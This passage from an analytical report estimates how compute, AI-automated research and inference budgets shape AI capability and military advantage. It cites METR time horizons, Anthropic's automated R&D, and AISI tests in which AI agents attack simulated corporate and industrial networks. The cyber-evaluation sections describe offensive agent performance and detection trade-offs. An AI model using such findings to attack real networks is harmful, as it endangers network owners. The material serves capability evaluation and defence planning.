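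*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper, puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the paper attributes most of the growth to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. This fits the compounding argument well. Growth has since sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a doubling about every 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

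These figures rule out a simple levelling-off of AI capability by late 2026, but they are less precise than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also do not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth was easier to achieve than the chart suggests.

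Compounding mistakes cannot be the whole explanation either. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If random slips caused its failures, it should have succeeded roughly half the time on nearly every task of about that length. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. There seem to be tasks that a model cannot do, and greater reliability on each step would not help with those.

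Many military users also need success rates far above 50%. An air-defence crew, for example, cannot run a model three times and throw away the bad outputs, as a planning staff can with drafts. If failures did occur at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 9 hours and a 99% horizon of only 23 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one accurately.

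Progress looks slower on work that can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons predicted from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. The exact ratios are unreliable because they depend on a rough conversion from general test scores, but the direction of the gap is consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are much tidier than most real jobs.

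### How much of the progress comes from compute

METR plots models' time horizons against release dates, not compute. Between models, developers buy more chips, improve their methods, collect better data and provide better tools. The trend reflects all of these changes, so a state that bought only chips would get only part of the improvement.

The scaling law gives a rough idea of how large that part might be. In the simulation by Gundlach and colleagues, the leading developer's effective compute (its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows about 14-fold a year. If mistakes per step fell in line with the Chinchilla formula, the tasks models can complete would get about 50% longer each year. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, they get about ten times longer. Either mistakes fall much faster than the formula implies, or most of the growth in task length comes from something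 the formula leaves out.

Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the recent acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI found that this acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training can reward the right ones. Such training uses a great deal of compute, so compute may improve performance in these fields more than the 2022 formula predicts. It would help less with tasks such as judging an enemy commander's intentions, where nobody can check large numbers of practice answers.

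The effects of compute and training methods are hard to separate, even in principle. Before Chinchilla, developers trained large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 on only one or two tokens per parameter. Training on closer to 20 reduced the models' error without using more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses this gain as a multiplier on compute, and the multiplier increases with the compute budget. The same discovery was therefore worth more to developers with more compute.

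### How far behind open-weight models are

If extra training compute gave the leading developers a large and lasting advantage, open-weight models, which anyone can download, should be falling further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

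The gap varies from model to model, with no obvious trend. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the gap has since grown by 29 days. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate a gap of about 4.4 months, and calculates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can at the same time. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to the others.

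These estimates may all understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on ones with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. Raschka also notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

A gap of a few months between the leading developers and those behind them is good evidence that capabilities spread quickly, but weaker evidence that compute has stopped mattering. Developers who are behind can read published research and train on the outputs of better models. If the leaders stopped publishing and restricted access to their models, the gap could widen even if the returns to compute stayed the same.

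### What a tenfold lead in compute would be worth

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of cheaper chips and better methods. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that every actor can get a better model for the same money, so those with the most compute tend to reach new capabilities first.

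Better chips and training methods let poorer states train models that only richer states could afford before, and let richer states train more capable ones. Suppose a model with some military use costs $100 million to train today, and chips and methods improve at the combined rate of 3.9-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues assume. The same model would cost about $26 million after one year and $6.6 million after two, so a much poorer state could train it. A state that kept spending $100 million could, after one year, train a model that would cost $390 million today.

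At the same rates, a state with a tenth of its rival's compute would reach the rival's present level in about 20 months if neither increased its spending, and in about ten months if both raised their spending 3.6-fold a year. These growth rates come from years before the current boom, so the real interval could be somewhat different, but it is probably closer to one year than to ten.

It is much less certain how much better the leader's model is at any one moment. If both states know the same methods and the Chinchilla formula describes their models' errors, the leader's model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the other state's can. If growth in effective compute explains the entire METR trend, the ratio is about 7.5. The evidence does not settle where the ratio falls between these figures, and it could well differ between jobs. A ratio near 7.5 is more likely for work that a computer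 can check, such as finding flaws in software, than for drafting a campaign plan.

Whether either figure matters depends on the task. For a task with a fixed standard, such as translating intercepted messages well enough for an analyst to use, the access effect dominates. The leader can do it first, but once the rival's model is good enough, a better model adds little. In a direct contest, such as one side's AI system looking for weaknesses in a network that the other side's system is defending, the leader may keep its advantage as long as its system remains better. That advantage could remain even if both sides' models score near the maximum on a benchmark.

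A rival can also use a freely available model instead of training its own. By Raschka's figures, any state with enough chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 had a model about three months behind the best one sold publicly, whatever its own training budget. The leader's extra compute gives it a better model than such a rival has only if the leader builds or obtains one well ahead of those freely available. Even without a better model, the leader can use its extra compute to run more copies or let each copy work for longer.

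Slow contracting can also waste a lead measured in months. A state that signed contracts as slowly as the US Department of Defense did after the 2025 reconciliation act could lose most of a ten-month lead before signing them all.

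## Whether more compute speeds up algorithmic research

A state can use extra chips to train larger models or to look for methods that get the same result from less compute. If its researchers find one, every chip it already owns becomes more useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of this algorithmic progress. In most of them, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three to ten each year.

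Algorithmic research uses a lot of compute because researchers can't tell from theory alone which ideas will work. To test a change to a model's design, a researcher trains one model with the change and one without, then compares them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such experiments and other training that never reached a public product, and the rest went to final training runs.

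Compute has since gained a second use in research. AI models now do part of the researchers' work by writing the code for experiments, running them and analysing the results. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think this share was probably still small compared with the share used for experiments.

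### A formula with two inputs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort with a standard formula from economics:

effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, whether people or AI models supply it. The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. Suppose the two weights are equal and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, which gives one unit of effort. With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

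effort = 2KL / (K + L)

Ten times the compute then gives 20/11, or about 1.8 times the effort. However large K becomes, effort never reaches 2, because the researchers cannot think of enough good experiments to use the extra chips. The same limit applies to a laboratory that keeps hiring researchers without buying chips, because most of the researchers end up waiting for a machine.

The table shows how much effort grows when only one input increases.

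| Increase in one input | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

With σ at 2, returns still diminish at first, but research effort has no ceiling. A laboratory with plenty of compute can make up for a shortage of researchers by testing many mediocre ideas. In all three columns, ten times as much of both inputs gives ten times the effort.

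### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from what AI companies bought. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs should increase its compute per researcher by σ per cent. They used 27 annual records of staff, pay, compute and prices from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and compute per researcher rose even faster. This gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

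Counting experiments near the largest scale, instead of raw compute, gave the opposite answer. Suppose a company has enough research compute to train its largest model three times. If its research compute and the size of its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can still run only three experiments at full scale. The elasticity estimated from these experiment counts was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

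Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The companies did not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year which implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but there is little reason to assume that when the figures are this far apart.

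The higher estimate also depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used another method. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below one would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes.

Cunningham and co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. A defence laboratory with its own cluster could run such an experiment fairly easily by varying teams' computing quotas for a few months.

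How much more compute speeds up algorithmic research depends largely on whether small experiments predict results in large models. If researchers can learn what they need at a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips, and compute is much less likely to limit their progress.

### Discoveries that only pay off at large scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed hundreds of past models and found little sign that better methods had changed how error falls with scale. If so, a good method saves small and large developers roughly the same proportion of compute. The paper estimated the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

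*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by experiment. Its researchers took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over the older design, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

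The researchers then compared two model designs across a range of sizes. Before 2017, developers of language models often used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process text one token at a time. Nearly all have since moved to the transformer, which can compare all the tokens in a passage at once. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high error, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower error, which takes more compute. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, this trend and the other gains multiply to a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

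The evidence for scale dependence is good at the sizes the researchers tested, but the 3,360-fold figure is much less certain. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and extending the trend to models hundreds of times larger magnifies any small error in it. The two big changes still accounted for most of the estimated gain when the researchers varied the difference between the trends by 25% in either direction. They did not run experiments on training data, which may explain part of the remaining gap, and they covered methods only through 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important. The older study, like the chess records, cannot easily separate better methods from greater scale, because later models also tended to be larger.

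Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which better methods raise a model's capability only up to a limit set by compute. Capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or the quality of the methods, whichever is lower. If both are 10, capability is 100. If automated research raises the quality of methods to 1,000 while compute stays at 10, capability is still 100. Doubling compute to 20 would then raise capability to 400.

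They also suggest a less discouraging explanation for the historical pattern. Developers expected to have far more compute every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that suited large models. Researchers who expected to stay short of chips might have found different methods.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would have been possible for a developer limited to either eight H100 GPUs or the total compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Among innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

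This is compatible with a large payoff from scale, because a method invented on a few chips can save the most compute when it is used on thousands. But half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. If one or two changes bring most of the gain, as the LSTM experiments suggest, each half's share of the progress depends mainly on which half contains those changes. A small team may also discard a method that looks unimpressive at the only scale it can test. Barnett's list cannot show how often this happens, because it includes only methods that developers went on to use.

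### When ideas get harder to find

Even with the right mix of researchers and chips, the next improvement may take more work than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern across a range of industries, products and firms. The number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips had risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. Chips kept improving exponentially because the industry kept adding researchers.

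AI research might escape this pattern if AI models become the researchers. A method that halves the compute needed to run a model lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Whether progress then speeds up depends on what economists call r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research.

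If r is 1.5 and AI models do all the research, the second doubling of efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much work as the first. But the first doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the second takes about 20% less time. If r were 0.7, the second doubling would take about 35% longer than the first, and progress would keep slowing unless the laboratory got more chips.

This calculation assumes that a lack of compute for experiments never slows the researchers down. With σ at 0.5 and a fixed amount of compute for experiments, twice as many researchers would produce only 1.33 times the effort. If r is 1.5, the second doubling would then take about 20% longer than the first, rather than 20% less time. Automated researchers can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas only if they can also get by with relatively fewer experiments.

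Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects in a single test. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that merges many benchmark results. Progress would keep accelerating on its own, with no further growth in chips or staff, if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, which works out at 9% per point.

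The gap between the 9% estimate and the 15% threshold could be smaller than it looks, because the threshold assumes that r is 1. If r is between 1.2 and 1.9, the threshold falls to between 13% and 8%, a range that includes the estimate. On the other hand, people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If staff were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point. Both papers judge that AI had not yet reached the threshold but was getting closer.

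### What Anthropic's 26% measures

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been close to zero at the start of the year. *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Claude also worked alongside staff on about 90% of their work, and that more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company at once.

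This is good evidence that AI can replace some research labour. It fits with a test described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from the year before.

The 26% is a share of the work, though, so it is a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done. Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If AI did 26% of them instantly and the staff moved to the rest, output would rise to about 1.8 times its original level, or only about 1.35 times if the staff did not move. Anthropic also based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and the 26% may include work that nobody would have bothered to do without an AI agent.

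The figure also doesn't show whether labour can replace experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI taking over tasks from human researchers but explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. A company could automate all of its research labour with 30,000 agents and still lack the chips to run their experiments.

METR studied the effect on Anthropic's progress more directly, spending eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and reviewing internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's scores on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times,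 and including other developers' models gave 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

Training compute is only part of what Anthropic uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A company would then need about 3.5 times as much labour to double its pace if its research compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if that compute also doubled. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. His case for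 lowering that share is persuasive, but the size of the correction depends on how much research compute Anthropic added.

An earlier dispute shows how much the elasticity matters. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if AI made its staff about 40 times more productive, ten times the fourfold gain they reported. Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that speeding up their work fivefold would be enough. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 nearly matches Anthropic's estimate, since 40 times the labour gives 1.95 times the research effort. An elasticity of one is closer to Redwood's, since five times the labour gives 2.2 times the effort. If METR is right that progress has already roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, then Anthropic's requirement was probably too high. If Tadepalli is right that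 extra compute caused much of the speedup, the dispute remains open.

### States with chips, and states with researchers

Suppose one government has ten units of chips and one of researchers, and another has one unit of chips and ten of researchers. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, each produces about 1.8 units of research effort. For the first government, a small increase in researchers would add a hundred times as much research effort as an equal increase in chips. For research, at least, it would gain far more from raising salaries or speeding up security clearances than from building another data centre.

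AI researchers change this comparison because they run on chips. If one unit of chips could replace one unit of human researchers, the first government could use 4.5 of its ten units of chips to run AI researchers. It would then have 5.5 units of each input and produce three times as much as before. The second government has almost no chips to spare, so its advantage in people would lose much of its value. In Anthropic's scenario for full automation, as The Decoder summarises it, only compute limits the pace of progress.

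No government can make such an even exchange yet. A government needs access to models good enough to do research, and people who can tell good results from bad. A ministry with very few experts might fill its data centre with worthless experiments and not notice for months. Access is becoming a smaller obstacle because open-weight models follow the best public ones closely, but the shortage of expert judgement could last longer.

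A government with researchers but few chips can still do useful algorithmic research. Barnett's evidence suggests that a team with eight good accelerators could have developed half of the methods in two leading models. Such a government could specialise in problems that call for small models, such as fitting target recognition onto a cheap drone chip. For methods that help only in very large models, its best option is probably to rent compute or join an ally's programme, since it may otherwise be unable to tell which of its ideas work.

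Both governments could also copy methods discovered elsewhere. If efficiency improves threefold a year and a state can use new methods six months after their discovery, it needs about 1.7 times as much compute to match a leader using the newest methods. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it needs about 3.2 times as much. Matching a training run that costs the leader $1 billion would therefore cost the copier about $1.7 billion at the threefold rate. Independent research that removed the whole delay would be worth up to $700 million on that run, and much less if it rediscovered what others were about to publish.

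Copying works less well when leading companies keep their methods secret. Anthropic made METR remove most of the evidence it had found most informative, in order to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks its methods would help competitors, though this does not show how long it can keep those methods secret. A state that steals a method also needs researchers who understand it well enough to adapt it to different chips and data.

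A state with few chips gets less from a stolen method if most of the method's value appears at large scale. According to the paper on the LSTM experiments, methods improved by an estimated 3,360-fold over a decade at the scale of 2023, but only about 20-fold for training runs of 10^16 FLOPs. A single H100 can perform 10^16 FLOPs in less than a minute, however, so any state that trains its own models works far above that scale. A state with few chips would still be at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than those two figures suggest.

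## Cyber operations and protein design: measured gains from more compute

A state with a good model still has to decide how long to let it work on each problem. Longer runs use more inference compute, and for most military work nobody has published what the extra compute achieves. Cyber operations are the main exception. They are also dual-use, because a model that can find weaknesses in a network is useful to both attackers and defenders.

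### Two simulated networks

The best measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested how well seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, could attack two simulated networks. A complete attack takes 32 steps on the first, which imitates a company's network, and seven on the second, which imitates an industrial control system. The researchers counted how many steps each model completed with different token budgets.

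Returns were logarithmic, and the researchers saw no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. Newer models also did better on the same budget. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. A 59% gain on 9.8 would be about six more steps, so a tenfold increase in budget could add around 70% as many steps as those 18 months of model progress did.

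The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial network, even the newest models averaged fewer than 1.5 of seven steps. Within months, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial network in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten. The token limit was still 100 million, so the industrial network became solvable because the model was better, not because it ran for longer.

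AISI also uses a larger set of short cyber tasks to estimate 80% time horizons, as METR does for software. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Twenty times the tokens gave seven times the horizon, so doubling it took about three times the tokens. Returns diminish much more slowly by this measure than in success rates, just as chess programs gain faster in odds than in rating points. The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate, though, because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more.

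Long runs are cheap by military standards. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. As the budget grows, the average cost of a success falls at first, because very short runs almost never succeed, then rises as more of the money goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. An intelligence agency that badly wanted a particular success would sensibly spend far more than the budget with the lowest average cost per success.

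The main weakness of these tests is the lack of opposition. The model starts with access to a small network, and AISI says that its simulated networks have no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off an alert. A model that tries something useless therefore loses only tokens, whereas on a defended network it might also be detected. If each action carried a hypothetical 2% risk of detection, a model would have a 52% chance of getting through 32 actions unnoticed, but less than a 2% chance of getting through 200. Using extra compute for more attempts could then make failure more likely. Using it to think before acting would not have this drawback, but the published results don't separate the two uses. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, also calls for tests with active defenders.

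### Why some tasks stop improving

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer runs help in other fields, using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, two of them on cyber tasks. All ten models that attempted the shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the company network, three of five were still improving at 100 million tokens. The weakest had stalled early and Mythos Preview had levelled off close to the top, so the first study's finding of no plateau does not hold for every later model.

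The table shows the average gain on the other five benchmarks when the researchers raised the budget from the usual maximum to a much larger one. The last column converts each gain to a common scale, assuming logarithmic returns.

| Benchmark | Token budgets compared | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
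| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On HealthBench, using more than 600 times as many tokens produced almost no improvement. The FrontierMath figure is much less certain than it looks, because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

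According to AISI, extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent that writes a program can run it, see the error and try again, but a model that gives medical advice gets no sign of whether the advice was right. Other results from the same study support this. Splitting the HealthBench budget between ten separate attempts raised the chance of at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. The models could produce better answers but could not identify them, and in long runs they sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

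An unreliable test limits the value of more compute. Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts are right, and it tests each one and stops at the first that passes. With a perfect test, it will find a right answer if it makes enough attempts. Now suppose the test also passes 5% of wrong answers. Out of 10,000 attempts, all 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones would pass, so the first answer to pass has only a 17% chance of being right, however many attempts the agent can make. A test that passed only 0.1% of wrong answers would raise that to 91%. Past a certain point, the agent's owner should spend money on a better test instead of more attempts.

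*AutoDataBench* (2026) gives a good example of useful checking. AI agents had to write tasks that another model would find suitably difficult. One agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when it had 180 minutes instead of 45. It could not work out the difficulty by reasoning alone, so it used the extra time to test its drafts on the other model and adjust them.

SWE-Bench Pro does not fit AISI's explanation well. A computer can test the answers, and in half of the runs the researchers told the model whether it had passed, yet the extra tokens barely helped. More than 90% of the failed runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and a reliable test does not help a model that cannot produce a different one. A weak model may also use a large token budget badly. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents lay out electronic circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored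 0.75 with 11 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with three times as many.

If AISI is right, military tasks with quick and accurate tests will keep benefiting from compute longest. Examples include finding flaws in software, factoring encryption keys and scheduling supply convoys, where a computer can add up the lorries and kilometres. Gains should level off early for judging which of two campaign plans is wiser, because the test comes too late or never. Computer war games fall in between. They give an agent thousands of quick results, but an agent that searches long enough may find a plan that works only because of a mistake in the simulation.

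This is still a prediction, and it relies heavily on one medical benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues note that the models may have lacked medical knowledge, or that the AI model marking the answers may have failed to recognise better ones. They also tested only one fairly simple way of using the extra tokens.

### More flaws found, few repaired

Among cyber tasks, extra compute has had its most visible real-world effect on finding software flaws. The number of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) publicly recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German technology site. The total for 2025 was 48,150. In July, forecasters still expected about 66,000 for 2026, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

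The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to searches with AI, but direct evidence for this is thin. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, the company's report on the first half of the year, Garrity could trace only 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI, about 3% of those published in that period. Many finders presumably don't mention their tools, and changes in reporting rules also raised the overall count. Nobody has published how much compute all these searches used, so a return can't be calculated from the totals.

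Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck estimates that the number of newly exploited flaws is about 1.4% of the number newly published, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. In the first half of 2026, the number exploited was 10% higher than in the previous six months, while the number published was 45% higher. Flaws that Garrity traced to AI were no more likely than others to be exploited.

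Even at a steady 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws rises because the total is growing rapidly. If that share held until mid-November, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws by then, compared with 495 by the end of June. The median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Google's narrower count grew too, from 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

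Repairs are much further behind. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its models to find flaws in important software, and it also searches open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) published these figures for its open-source search as of 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
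| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired by the maintainers | 629 |

The models found about six candidate vulnerabilities for every one that the firms reviewed. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that a shortage of people to check the findings is holding it back. More compute would lengthen the queue of findings waiting for review. After that review, maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to write, test and release the repairs.

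VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even lower figure of 217 repairs, based on Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither total includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair quietly in their own products. The trend is also better than VulnCheck's title suggests. In May, maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to figures Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's page. By November, they had repaired 12% of a much larger number of reports.

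AI could also write the repairs, but it may not yet do so reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or changed how the program behaved. Six hard cases are weak evidence of how models would handle the thousands of simpler flaws. A faulty repair can still pass the available tests, so the problem of the imperfect check applies here too.

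Repairs go faster when the people who look for flaws also control the software. During a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to look for faulty settings in its own cloud platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. A defence ministry could do the same on networks it runs, but it would be much harder with software inside a missile or a radar, where every change may need the manufacturer's help and new testing.

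### Attackers first, defenders later

If both sides search for flaws with more and more compute, who benefits? Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later. Their model uses a contest success function, a formula that relates an attacker's expected success to what each side invests. Suppose a system has N flaws, and effort is measured so that one unit finds one flaw. If the attacker spends A and the defender D, the attacker can expect to hold this many flaws that the defender has not found:

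unknown flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that the defender has missed a given one. In a system with 100 flaws, two sides that each find ten at random will have about one in common, so the attacker keeps about nine. If each finds 50, the attacker keeps about 25. If each finds 90, the attacker keeps about nine again, and if each finds all 100, none are left. More effort on both sides helps the attacker until each has found half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

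In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. The Glasswing figures show that this can be far from true, but the assumption is easy to change. If both sides make the same effort x on a system with N flaws, and the defender repairs a share f of the flaws it finds, the attacker can still use x × (1 − f × x / N) flaws. The table applies this formula to a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws found by each side | All repaired | Half repaired | One in eight repaired |
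|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 25 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 75 | 19 | 47 | 68 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

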